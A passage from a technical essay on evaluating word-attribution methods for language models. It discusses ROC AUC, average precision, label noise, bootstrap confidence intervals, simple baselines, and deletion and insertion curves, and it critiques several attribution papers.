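Picov and Goru (2026) report such a spread in *RoPE-LIME*. They took 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and labelled the five most influential words in each. Their method is a version of LIME in which a small open model re-scores the response of a closed one. Its AUC averaged 0.563 and ranged from 0.125 to 1 across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.16. On the same questions, Dehghani and colleagues' gSMILE averaged 0.431 and ranged from 0 to 0.792, with a standard deviation of 0.18. When 12 words, five of them labelled, are ordered at random, the AUC also has a standard deviation of 0.18, so if the questions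 were about that long, their shortness could account for nearly all of the spread.

### Choices that change the number

Attribution scores can be negative, so the analyst has to decide whether a word with a large negative score counts as important. Suppose "is" scores −0.30 in the example instead of 0.05. If the analyst ranks words by signed score, "is" comes last and the AUC stays at 0.875. Ranking by absolute value moves it to second, ahead of "life", and lowers the AUC to 0.75.

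The right choice depends on what the labels mean and on how the method defines its scores. Picov and Goru use absolute values, and their method needs them. Its surrogate predicts how far the response's probabilities move when the analyst masks some words, and each word is coded as 1 when it stays in the prompt. Keeping an influential word makes the movement smaller, so the word tends to get a negative coefficient. Ranking by signed coefficients would put the most influential words at the bottom. (Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUC of a into 1 − a.)

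Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, explained a model that predicts whether Indian courts will accept or reject an appeal. Positive scores pointed towards acceptance, but law students had labelled the passages that mattered without recording which outcome each one supported. When the model predicted rejection, Rawal and colleagues therefore reversed all the signs, so that a high score always meant support for the prediction. With absolute values, a passage that counted strongly against the prediction would also have ranked high.

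Ties matter most for sparse methods such as ContextCite, which give many parts of the input a score of exactly zero. Suppose a sparse method gives "meaning" 0.40 and the other five words zero. "Meaning" has the higher score in its four pairs and "life" ties in its four, so the AUC is (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75. The five tied words enter the curve together and produce a single diagonal line. If software adds them one at a time instead, the AUC can range from 0.5 to 1 depending on the order. When Mihaila selects a fixed number of top words to compute F1, he breaks ties in favor of the word that comes earlier in the text. That rule is a harmless way to make a selection reproducible, but applied to this ROC curve it would put "life" last and give an AUC of 0.5.

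People usually label words, while models process tokens, so the analyst also has to combine the scores of a word's tokens. Mihaila takes the highest score. Walker and Ewetz average token scores to get sentence scores. A third option, summing, is the only one of the three that preserves the total, which matters for a method that satisfies completeness. Suppose the model splits "meaning" into "mean" with a score of 0.30 and "ing" with 0.06. The maximum (0.30) and the sum (0.36) both still rank the word above "What", so the AUC remains 0.875. The average (0.18) ranks it below "What", and the AUC falls to 0.75.

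Merging can even lift random scores above 0.5. If every token gets a random number between 0 and 1, a word made of two tokens beats a word made of one with the following probability:

| How the pieces are merged | Chance that the two-token word wins |
| --- | --- |
| average | 0.50 |
| maximum | 0.67 |
| sum | 0.83 |

Annotators tend to label content words, which are often longer and rarer than words like "of" and so more likely to be split into several tokens. Taking the maximum or the sum of the token scores may then raise a method's AUC just because split words get higher scores. To detect this, the analyst can give the tokens random scores, merge them in the same way, and use the resulting AUC as the baseline instead of 0.5.

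Chat models add formatting tokens around the user's words. Annotators don't label these tokens, so they count as unlabelled words if the analyst keeps them in the ranking. Four formatting tokens with scores near zero would raise the example's AUC from 0.875 to 0.94, since both labelled words score higher than all four. A single formatting token with a score of 0.50 would instead lower the AUC from 0.875 to 0.70. Nguyen's results for formatting tokens showed that such a high score is realistic. Leaving these tokens out makes sense when the question is which of the user's words mattered, but the paper should say so. Long standard instructions at the start of a prompt have the same effect, as do any other words that no annotator would label.

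### Averaging per prompt or pooling all tokens

With more than one prompt, the analyst can compute an AUC for each and average them, or pool the words from all the prompts and compute a single AUC. Suppose two prompts each have one labelled and one unlabelled word. In the first, the labelled word scores 0.9 and the unlabelled word 0.6. In the second, they score 0.4 and 0.1. Each prompt has an AUC of 1, so the average is 1. Pooling also compares words from different prompts, and the second prompt's labelled word (0.4) scores below the first prompt's unlabelled word (0.6). Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

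Pooling scores across prompts can also hide a method's failure within each prompt. Suppose one prompt has nine labelled words that score 0.8 and one unlabelled word that scores 0.9, while another has one labelled word that scores 0.1 and nine unlabelled words that score 0.2. Within each prompt, every labelled word ranks below every unlabelled one, so the average AUC is 0. But the nine labelled words in the first prompt score higher than the nine unlabelled words in the second, so 81 of the 100 pooled pairs are ranked correctly and the pooled AUC is 0.81.

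Mihaila pools all the tokens of a dataset. The HateXplain dataset has 752 test posts from social media. If all the posts had the same numbers of labelled and unlabelled words, only one in 752 pairs of a labelled and an unlabelled word would come from the same post. The pooled AUC therefore depends almost entirely on whether scores from different texts are on a common scale. ExpNet's scores should be, since it learned to output the probability that a human would highlight a word. Raw attention weights are not, because they add up to 1 over each text, so the average token gets 0.10 in a ten-token post and 0.02 in a fifty-token one.

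Rescaling the scores can remove this problem or create it. Dividing each score in the first pair of prompts by its prompt's total gives 0.6 and 0.4 in one prompt and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other, which raises the pooled AUC from 0.75 to 1. The average per-prompt AUC stays at 1 because dividing by a positive total cannot change the order of scores within a prompt.

Averaging seems better for most uses of attribution, because someone who asks which words influenced a response wants to compare words within that prompt, not across prompts. Pooling suits a tool that applies one fixed threshold to every text, because its scores need a common scale.

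Averaging has drawbacks too. A six-word prompt counts as much as a six-hundred-word one, although its AUC is far noisier. A prompt in which annotators labelled every word, or none, has no AUC because there are no pairs of labelled and unlabelled words to compare. Rawal and colleagues dropped court cases of both kinds and averaged over the remaining texts, weighting passages by length. On 101 cases, their own method, which scores text by how well it predicts the model's decisions, reached 0.77. SHAP reached 0.74, Integrated Gradients 0.65, LIME 0.62 and random scores 0.47. Dropping texts without labels is hard to avoid, but it means that a method's score doesn't fall when it highlights words in texts where annotators found nothing important.

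### Precision and recall when few words are labelled

In a long prompt with few labels, a method can have a high AUC even if its top-ranked words are all wrong. If a prompt has 1,002 words and the two labelled words rank 50th and 100th, each outranks at least 90 per cent of the 1,000 unlabelled words, and the AUC is 0.93. A reader who looks at the top 20 words will find neither labelled word.

Precision-recall curves put more weight on the top of the list. Precision is the share of highlighted words that are labelled, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. Average precision, a common summary of the curve, is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the labelled words. In the long prompt it is (1/50 + 2/100)/2 = 0.02. In the "meaning of life" example, precision is 1 at "meaning" (rank 1) and 2/3 at "life" (rank 3), so the average precision is 0.83.

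The usual chance level for average precision is the share of words that are labelled, here 2/6 or 0.33. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) shows that this is only an approximation, and a poor one for short lists. With five items, two of them relevant, the share is 0.40, but the mean average precision over all random orderings is 0.593. Bestgen's formula gives 0.53 for six words with two labels, so the example beats chance by 0.30 rather than 0.50. The error was below 0.01 in all of Bestgen's cases with at least 600 items, but few prompts have that many sentences, and many have fewer than 600 words. When only the top k items count, *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) provides formulas for the mean and variance of the score under random ordering.

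Unlike ROC AUC, average precision changes when the analyst swaps the two classes and reverses the signs of the scores. In the example, the other four words become the positive class, and the task becomes finding the unimportant words. The same seven pairs are in the right order, so the ROC AUC is still 0.875, but the average precision rises from 0.83 to 0.95.

Rawal and colleagues made this swap on film reviews with human highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.58 to 0.95 for their method and from 0.26 to 0.92 for random scores. They chose ROC AUC as their main measure for this reason, arguing that the share of text marked as important depends on annotators' habits.

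The swap shows that a precision-recall area means little without its random baseline. Relative to that baseline, the change is much smaller, with the method's area 43 per cent of the way from random to perfect before the swap and about 38 per cent after it. The asymmetry can also be useful, because finding a few important words in a long text is a different task from finding the many unimportant ones. On the court cases, the four attribution methods ranked in the same order on both measures.

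In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against the frequent recommendation to use precision-recall curves whenever one class is rare. They show that the area under the precision-recall curve can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive labels are more common. When attribution scores are pooled across prompts, such a group could be the prompts whose annotators highlighted a larger share of the words. The choice between the two curves should depend on how people will use the attribution. Average precision, perhaps with a cut-off, better reflects the experience of someone who checks only the top few words, while ROC AUC measures the ordering of all the words in the prompt.

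### Confidence intervals from whole prompts

Words in the same prompt do not provide independent evidence about a method, because they share a response, an annotator and often a surrogate model, and some methods require their scores to add up to a fixed total. One badly fitted surrogate can misrank every word in a prompt. An analyst who treats 50 prompts of 40 words each as 2,000 independent observations will therefore usually get a confidence interval that is too narrow.

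If each prompt has m words and any two words in the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a simple average over words is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the words were independent. With 40 words per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 4.9, so the correct interval is about 2.2 times as wide as one that assumes independence. The same problem arises for an AUC, although an AUC is not a simple average over words.

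The usual remedy is a bootstrap over prompts. The analyst draws, for example, 50 prompts at random, with replacement, from a set of 50, keeping all the words, scores and labels of each prompt drawn. The analyst then computes the average or pooled AUC, repeats both steps a few thousand times, and reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. If several prompts are variations on one question, or several responses come from one prompt, the analyst should draw them as a group.

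To compare two methods, the analyst computes both AUCs on each resampled set and records the difference. Some prompts are hard for every method, and taking the difference removes much of that shared variation.

With a single prompt, every draw returns the same prompt, so the interval has no width. That would be misleading for the "meaning of life" example, where it is better to count the possible orderings, as above.

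The figures of 0.16 and 0.18 from Picov and Goru are standard deviations, not confidence intervals, and describe how much the AUC varied from question to question. Dividing them by √50 gives the standard errors of the average AUCs, and approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.52 to 0.61 for their method and 0.38 to 0.48 for gSMILE. Their method was therefore slightly better than chance on these labels, and gSMILE was slightly worse.

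Knowing what a researcher resampled also helps readers interpret a confidence interval. Mihaila's 95 per cent intervals for ExpNet's F1 are ±0.079 on 161 sentences from CoLA, a grammar dataset, and ±0.007 on the 752 HateXplain posts. Other things being equal, the larger sample should make the interval about half as wide, but it is about one-eleventh as wide. Differences between the datasets or in the unit of resampling may explain part of the gap.

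A bootstrap of the final scores does not correct for choices the analyst made after seeing the results. In a second experiment, on questions with labelled supporting sentences, Picov and Goru tried 18 combinations of two sampling settings and reported the best one for each range of prompt lengths. For the 24 prompts with 12 or more sentences, the best combination had an average AUC of 0.815 and the runner-up 0.683. Some of that lead is probably luck, because they used the same 24 prompts to choose the best combination and to score it. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the settings on separate prompts, or account for it by repeating the choice within every bootstrap resample.

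## What does a high AUC against proxy labels show?

A high AUC is evidence that a method finds the words a model used, but only if the annotators labelled those words. When a model relies on an odd shortcut, a method that correctly identifies the shortcut gets a lower AUC than one that highlights the words a reader would pick.

### What each kind of label records

| Label | Who or what makes it | What it marks |
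| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword | the experimenter | words that seem central to the prompt |
| Human rationale | annotators | words that justify the correct answer |
| Question sentence | a search for question marks and question words | the user's request |
| Graded sentence | a language model | sentences that seem informative or relevant |
| Supporting span | one or more language models | words needed to answer correctly |

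These labels don't depend on how the explained model works, so two models that reach an answer in different ways get the same labels. Researchers still often call them ground truth. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), for example, describes a comparison with "ground-truth attributions".

Human rationales became common in research on classifiers. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, brought together texts in which people had marked the evidence for the correct label. In one such dataset, e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing", people marked "Five" and "ten", the words that justify the answer "contradiction".

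But a model may not have used the sentences at all. Fayyaz and colleagues found that, before any extra training, the open models they tested were right on e-SNLI about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing among three answers. Some models gave the same answer whatever the input, so no particular word explained the choice. Yet when they prompted Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, to name the words behind the correct answer, the words it named matched the human highlights with an F1 of up to 51. Its attention weights reached 49, and random words scored 27.

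The same experiments also offer some support for human labels. When Fayyaz and colleagues trained the models on the task, accuracy rose a lot, and the F1 of gradient × input on Llama-2-7B rose from 37 to 46, plausibly because a model has to use the words that carry the evidence in order to answer well. Human rationales are therefore probably a better guide to a model that is good at the task than to one that is bad at it.

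### Labels made by rules and by other models

Researchers who study long responses often get labels from rules or language models instead of human annotators, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows which parts of the prompt truly influenced the response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* uses several labels of this kind. Its method trains a small network, the surrogate, to assign a low score, or energy, to prompts and responses that belong together. A prompt sentence's importance to the surrogate is how much the energy rises when that sentence is removed.

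One test checked whether the sentence containing the user's question ranked first in each of 769 prompts. Scores were averaged as the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for a question ranked first, ½ for one ranked second, and so on. The full surrogate scored 0.89, and a version trained only to recognise the target model's overall style scored 0.69. The test is useful because a surrogate that ignores the question is clearly defective. However, questions were identified by their question marks and question words, so a program that searches for those would get a perfect score without using any information about the model.

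Two other tests used labels from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model. In one, Gemini graded the sentences of 500 responses from 0 (filler) to 5 (central claim), and the surrogate's ranking correlated with the grades at 0.71. In the other, Gemini wrote 500 sets of three sentences: a response sentence, a prompt sentence that supports it, and a distractor on the same topic that does not. The surrogate ranked the supporting sentence above the distractor 95 per cent of the time. These labels reflect the connections Gemini judged plausible, which can differ from those the target model used.

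Comparing several methods against more than one reference shows how much the source of the labels matters. On WikiBio, where a model writes a short biography from a list of facts, the paper checked whether each method's top-ranked sentence was among the two that another method, used as the reference, scored highest. One reference was string matching, which looks for facts whose wording reappears in the response. Another was leave-one-out, with the log-probability of the response sentence as the target score.

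| Method | Match with string matching | Match with leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout | 0.996 | 0.119 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.905 | 0.432 |
| Energy-based method | 0.712 | 0.581 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.346 | 0.488 |
| LIME | 0.168 | 0.761 |
| Input × gradient | 0.159 | 0.251 |

Attention rollout, which traces attention through successive layers, ranks best against the string-matching labels and worst against leave-one-out, so anyone who had only the string-matching labels would have picked it. LIME ranks near the bottom against string matching and first against leave-one-out. Part of LIME's success is expected, because this version also used drops in log-probability. Leave-one-out is an imperfect reference because it handles redundant facts poorly, but it measures an effect on the model, while string matching doesn't involve the model at all.

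Changing which language model supplies the labels can have a similar effect. In the paper, several models rated the same prompt sentences for responses that GPT-4o-Mini, a small OpenAI model, had written to users' questions. GPT-4o-Mini's own ratings had the highest AUC of any method (0.85) when Gemini's ratings were the labels, but the lowest (0.64) when Llama-3.1-8B's were.

Even these match rates are hard to interpret without a random baseline. If a prompt has two sentences and the reference gives them different scores, both count as correct, so every method matches. With three sentences and three different scores, a random choice matches two times out of three. With 15 sentences, about the average in the paper's benchmarks, the random match rate falls to 0.13, close to attention rollout's 0.119 in the table. The paper treats all these comparisons as tests of plausibility and says they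 do not confirm any influence on the model's generation. It also warns that human annotations often reflect people's prior expectations.

### Why agreement between annotators is not enough

Papers often defend their labels by showing that annotators agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

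If two annotators agree on 97 per cent of words and would agree on 70 per cent by chance, κ is (0.97 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.9. A κ near 1 shows that the labels are consistent. Two annotators who always highlight only the nouns would have a κ of 1, even if the nouns had no influence on the model's output.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used language models to annotate 2,000 items. Each item joins a passage from a story summary in the NarrativeQA dataset to a science passage and question from SciQ. In the paper's example, a passage about a woman returning to her village precedes the sentence "Photosynthesis primarily occurs in the leaves of the plant, where chloroplasts capture light." The question asks where in the plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. The attribution explains the first token of the model's answer.

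GPT-4o and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, marked the tokens in the science passage that a reader needs to answer the question. Only tokens that both models marked became labels. Their agreement was high, with an F1 of 0.91 and a κ of 0.89. This F1 means that both models marked about 84 per cent of the tokens that at least one of them marked.

Two models from the same company, given the same instruction, could agree only because they share tendencies. Pramanik and colleagues therefore had two human experts label a sample of 200 items. About 93 per cent of the automatic labels matched the experts' labels, and they covered about 88 per cent of the tokens that the experts marked. This is good evidence that the automatic labels capture what people think supports the answer.

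A high AUC is much weaker evidence about influence. A language model can correctly answer that photosynthesis happens in leaves without reading the passage. In that case the words of the question may have influenced the answer most, but the annotators could not label them because their instructions covered only the science passage. An experimenter could check for this by asking the question without the passage and keeping only the items that the model then gets wrong. On those items the passage at least made a difference, although the experimenter still wouldn't know which of its words did.

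### When label errors are harmless

Suppose that some words are important to the model and the rest are not, and that annotators make mistakes when labelling the important ones. A share *a* of the labelled words are unimportant, and a share *b* of the unlabelled words are important. Suppose also that the mistakes are unrelated to the attribution scores, so labelled and unlabelled words have the same distribution of scores among the important words, and likewise among the unimportant words. Let *A* be the AUC that the method would get with correct labels.

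A labelled–unlabelled pair then falls into one of four groups. With a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and A = 0.9, they are:

| Labelled word is really | Unlabelled word is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled word scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| important | unimportant | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| important | important | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| unimportant | unimportant | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| unimportant | important | 0.02 | 0.1 |

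Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives an observed AUC of 0.78. In general,

observed AUC = (1 − a)(1 − b)A + ½[(1 − a)b + a(1 − b)] + ab(1 − A)

which simplifies to

observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

Label errors of this kind multiply every AUC's difference from 0.5 by the same factor, here 0.7. A second method with a true AUC of 0.8 would have an observed AUC of 0.71, so it would still rank below the first. The order of methods stays the same as long as a + b is less than 1. At exactly 1, the labels carry no information and every method gets 0.5, and above 1 the order reverses.

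This result comes from research on training classifiers with unreliable labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues showed in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) that one can optimise the AUC without knowing the error rates, and a poster for the paper calls the measure "corruption-immune". *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits them with the first proof that training for AUC on corrupted labels has the same solution as training on clean ones. The formula itself appears, in terms of a loss rather than an AUC, in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019):

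R_corrupted = (θ − θ′)R + K(1 − θ + θ′)/2

Here θ = 1 − a is the share of labelled items that are truly positive, and θ′ = b is the share of unlabelled items that are truly positive. If the loss counts wrongly ordered pairs, then K = 1 and R = 1 − AUC, and rearranging gives the formula above.

The errors still shrink the gap between the two methods from 0.10 to 0.07, so if the AUC varies from prompt to prompt as much as before, an experimenter needs about twice as many prompts to detect the difference. With these error rates, even a perfect method would get only 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85 on average. If a method scores well above that on a large sample, its scores must be related to the annotators' mistakes.

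If we treat the experts' judgement as the truth, their check of the HETA labels gives rough values for a and b. About 7 per cent of the labelled tokens were wrong, so a is about 0.07. The value of b depends on how many tokens matter. If experts would mark 10 tokens out of 100, the labels miss about 1.2 of those 10. About 90 tokens are unlabelled, so b is about 0.013. A method with an AUC of 0.90 against the experts' labels would then get about 0.87 against the automatic ones. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors are unlikely to affect the ranking of methods. That seems right if the errors are unrelated to the scores and the aim is to predict what experts would mark.

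### When label errors reverse the order

Annotators make systematic mistakes. They tend to overlook small words like "not" and notice nouns and emotive words, and an attribution method can be biased in the same way.

Suppose a sentiment classifier relies on "not" and "good" in the sentence "The film was not good today", but an annotator labels "film" and "good". Method A gives "not" 0.5, "good" 0.4 and "film" 0.1. Method B gives "good" 0.5, "film" 0.4 and "not" 0.1. Both give the other three words scores near zero.

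| | AUC against the true words | AUC against the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 1 | 0.75 |
| Method B | 0.875 | 1 |

Method A ranks the two words that matter above all the others, so its true AUC is 1. Against the labels, it puts only six of the eight pairs in the right order, because it ranks the labelled words "good" and "film" below "not", though above the other three unlabelled words. Method B ranks "film" above "not", which puts one pair in the wrong order against the truth and none against the labels.

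One of the two labelled words shouldn't have a label, so a is 0.5, and one of the four unlabelled words should have one, so b is 0.25. If these errors were unrelated to the scores, the formula predicts that method A would average 0.63 and method B 0.59, and that 0.63 would be the highest average any method could get. Method B instead gets 1 because it makes the same mistake as the annotator.

Adding more prompts does not correct systematic errors in the labels. If annotators overlook "not" in every review, a larger sample will only make the experimenter more confident that method B is better. Adding a second annotator who also overlooks "not" does not help either, because the two will agree closely while making the same mistake.

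*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the guarantee for AUC to a broad class of label errors whose rate varies from item to item (here, from word to word). Under these errors, an algorithm that has enough data to learn the best ranking for the noisy labels has also learned the best ranking for the clean ones. The guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between imperfect attribution methods, which are what an evaluator needs, because two imperfect rankings can change places even when the best possible ranking stays the same.

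### gSMILE's keyword test

The gSMILE paper shows how these problems play out in practice. Dehghani and colleagues explain a closed model by changing the prompt and watching how its response changes. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Create altered prompts by dropping or replacing words, and have the model write a new response to each.
2. Measure how far each new response has moved from the original. They use Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance that the words of one text must travel, in a space of word meanings, to become the words of the other.
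3. Discard altered prompts whose effect on the response is not statistically significant.
4. Weight the remaining prompts by their similarity to the original, so that small edits count for more.
5. Fit a linear regression, as in LIME, that predicts the movement of the response from which words remained in the prompt.

The third step seems questionable. If dropping "the" barely changes the response, that is evidence that "the" is unimportant, but the procedure discards this evidence before fitting the regression.

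Dehghani and colleagues measured what they call attribution accuracy on ten prompts and variations of them, with 64 altered versions of each. (A six-word prompt has 64 subsets of words, while a nine-word prompt has 512.) They labeled critical keywords 1 and all other words 0, then averaged the results over the prompts for three older models.

| Model | Published accuracy of the model | Attribution accuracy | Attribution F1 | ROC AUC |
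| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The AUCs are well above 0.5, so gSMILE tends to give high scores to the words that its developers considered important. High accuracy is weaker evidence, because most words in a prompt are not keywords. For "What is the meaning of life?", a method that highlights nothing is right about four of the six words, an accuracy of 0.67. GPT-3.5 and Llama have the same AUC but very different F1 scores, which suggests that the cut-off for highlighting suited one model better than the other.

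Dehghani and colleagues conclude that Claude 2.1 has the more reliable attribution pattern, based on a gap of 0.04 in AUC over ten prompts and their variations. If AUCs vary from prompt to prompt as much as they did for Picov and Goru, the average over ten prompts has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.06. The gap could therefore easily be due to chance, even though all three models were tested on the same prompts.

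### gSMILE's test of faithfulness

The paper also tests what it calls faithfulness by correlating the models' published accuracy with their attribution scores. The rationale is that a better model should put more weight on the relevant words. Published accuracy has a correlation of 0.994 with the AUC and about 0.80 with both attribution accuracy and F1.

Each correlation is based on only three points, one per model. For three points, under the usual assumption of normally distributed data, the p-value has a simple form:

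p = (2/π) × arccos |r|

For r = 0.994, p is 0.07, so three unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7 per cent of the time. To reach the usual 5 per cent level, r would have to exceed 0.997. For the correlations of 0.80, p is 0.41. The paper reports three correlations and emphasises the largest, and the chance that at least one of three would be this strong is higher than 7 per cent.

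The result is weaker still because GPT-3.5 and Llama tie at an AUC of 0.84, so Claude's AUC affects only the sign of the correlation. The correlation would be 0.994 if Claude scored anything above 0.84, and −0.994 if it scored anything below. The result therefore depends on the AUCs only in that Claude's was higher than the other two, by a small gap that could be luck.

Testing more models would not make this a test of faithfulness, because the AUC would still measure agreement with hand-picked keywords and the published accuracy would still come from other questions. A perfect correlation would show that gSMILE matches the keywords better on models with higher published accuracy. This could happen because those models rely more on the keywords, or because their responses vary in ways that a linear regression can fit more easily.

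The comparison also ranks models rather than attribution methods. All three rows use gSMILE, so the table doesn't show whether LIME or a random ordering would have done worse. gSMILE scored below chance in Picov and Goru's comparison, which used different prompts, labels and models, so an AUC of 0.84 on one set of keywords predicts little about its AUC on another.

### HETA's score for finding the evidence

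Pramanik and colleagues compare ten attribution methods on four models. Their own method, HETA, combines three quantities for each token: how much attention flows from it to the position of the answer, how sharply the log-probability curves as the token's embedding changes (measured with the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives), and how much the distribution over next tokens shifts when the token is masked.

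They score each method by Dependent Sentence Attribution, or DSA. The method's scores over the two passages are first rescaled to add up to 1. In the definition in the paper's appendix,

DSA = (share of the total on labelled tokens) − (share of the total on the story passage)

If a method puts 0.6 of its total attribution on labelled tokens, 0.3 on the rest of the science passage and 0.1 on the story, its DSA is 0.5. HETA's scores are never negative, so its DSA lies between −1 (everything on the story) and 1 (everything on labelled tokens).

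Half of the 40 DSA scores in the results table exceed this limit of 1. HETA scores 4.80 on GPT-J, 5.10 on Llama, 4.25 on Phi-3 and 4.65 on Qwen2.5. Four other methods score between 2.05 and 3.78, and the remaining five score between −0.52 and −0.09. Signed attributions cannot explain HETA's scores, although they could in principle exceed the limit, since values of 5 and −4 also add up to 1.

The reported numbers must therefore measure something other than the stated definition. If they differ from it by the same constant factor for every method, the ranking of methods still holds. If some methods' scores were never rescaled, the ranking could partly reflect how large each method's raw numbers are. HETA also has the highest F1 against the same labels, and F1 cannot exceed 1. This makes it more likely that HETA does match the labels well, but the size of its lead in DSA can't be interpreted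 until the scale is clear.

The paper's main text defines DSA differently, by adding up the scores of the important tokens that the method selects in the science passage, whether or not they have labels. The difference matters a lot. In the photosynthesis example, the story passage has 15 words and the science passage has 13. Suppose that "Photosynthesis" and "leaves" are the labelled words, and that a method selects every word with a positive score. Three rules that never run the model would then get the following scores:

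| Rule | DSA, appendix | DSA, main text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same score for every word | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Same score for every word of the science passage, zero for the story | 0.15 | 1 |
| Everything on the word that matches the model's answer | 1 | 1 |

Under the main text's definition, a method gets a perfect score just by ranking the passage closer to the question first, because the evidence always comes second. Shuffling the order of the two passages would remove that advantage. Under the appendix's definition, a method gets a perfect score by finding the answer word in the text, since the annotators' labels include the answer. A model that copies its answer from the passage may well rely on that word. But finding the word would earn the same score on a model that already knew the answer, so a high DSA doesn't show whether the model relied on it.

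The table's caption describes the labels as human-annotated, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 made them.

### Baselines that a useful method must beat

A random ordering is the minimum standard for any method, but it is an easy one to beat. Annotators mostly label content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. A rule that gives every content word a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0 will therefore beat a random ordering on almost any set of labels, with no information about the model. Some simple rules do very well on "What is the meaning of life?", with "meaning" and "life" as the labelled words:

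| Rule | ROC AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Content words high, other words low | 1 |
| Longer words higher | 0.94 |
| Later words higher | 0.875 |

The content-word rule does only slightly worse on longer prompts. One of gSMILE's prompts adds "from men's perspective" to the question. If the labelled words are still "meaning" and "life", the rule scores them the same as "men's" and "perspective" and gets an AUC of 0.86. That is between the 0.84 and 0.88 that gSMILE achieved across its test prompts. This shows that a method can reach an AUC in this range without using any information about the model. It doesn't prove that the rule would match gSMILE overall, because Dehghani and colleagues do not list the labels for every prompt.

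The right baseline depends on the labels. If they mark question sentences, it is a search for question marks, and if they include the answer, it is string matching. The energy-surrogate paper includes string matching among its methods, and its results show that string matching alone matches such labels well. All methods and baselines should explain the same responses from the same model and treat ties and split words the same way. Evaluations should report the difference in AUC between the method and the best baseline, with a confidence interval from resampled prompts.

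Another option is to make the labels harder to guess by comparing content words only with other content words. In the longer question, a method has to rank "meaning" and "life" above "men's" and "perspective", and the content-word rule's AUC drops to 0.5. In the original six-word question, every content word is labelled, so there is nothing to compare them with and the AUC is undefined. An experimenter therefore can't use that prompt to distinguish a good attribution method from a list of content words, even with repeated runs.

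A method that beats these baselines predicts the labels better than simple rules do. Showing that the labels also reflect what influences the model requires evidence about the model itself, such as a signal the experimenter has planted in it or prompts on which its answer is known to change when the labelled words are missing.

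## Can influence be measured by removing words instead of labelling them?

In a removal test, the experimenter removes the words that an attribution ranks highest. If the target score then falls a lot, those words probably mattered, whether or not a human reader would have chosen them.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, introduced the two curves that later work builds on. In a deletion test, the experimenter blacks out pixels a few at a time, most important first, and plots the classifier's output after each step. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The area under the curve is the score for each test. A good ranking gives a small deletion area, because the output falls early, and a large insertion area, because the output recovers early.

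With text, the experimenter removes words. Suppose a model gives the review "Slow, clumsy, overlong film" a 0.9 probability of being negative, and an empty review a 0.1 probability. Removing "clumsy" lowers the probability by 0.4, removing "slow" or "overlong" lowers it by 0.2 each, and removing "film" changes nothing. The effects are additive. Method A ranks the words "clumsy", "slow", "overlong", "film". Method B ranks them "film", "slow", "overlong", "clumsy".

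| Words removed or restored | Deletion, method A | Deletion, method B | Insertion, method A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Area | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With n equal steps and scores f₀ to fₙ, the area is

area = (1/n) × (½f₀ + f₁ + … + fₙ₋₁ + ½fₙ)

For method A's deletion curve, this is ¼ × (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.35. A random order averages 0.5 on this review, so method A does better than chance and method B does worse.

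Method A's areas under the deletion and insertion curves sum to 1.0, the score of the full review plus the score of the empty one. This is true of any ranking when each word's effect doesn't depend on which other words are present, so the insertion curve then adds no information. When words overlap, the sum is larger. In the earlier example, where either "dull" or "tedious" was enough for the answer "negative", removing or restoring those two words gives an area of 0.75 on each curve, for a total of 1.5. If both words are needed for that answer, each area is 0.25 and the total is 0.5. Reporting both areas, along with the scores for the full and empty prompts, therefore shows whether words act jointly.

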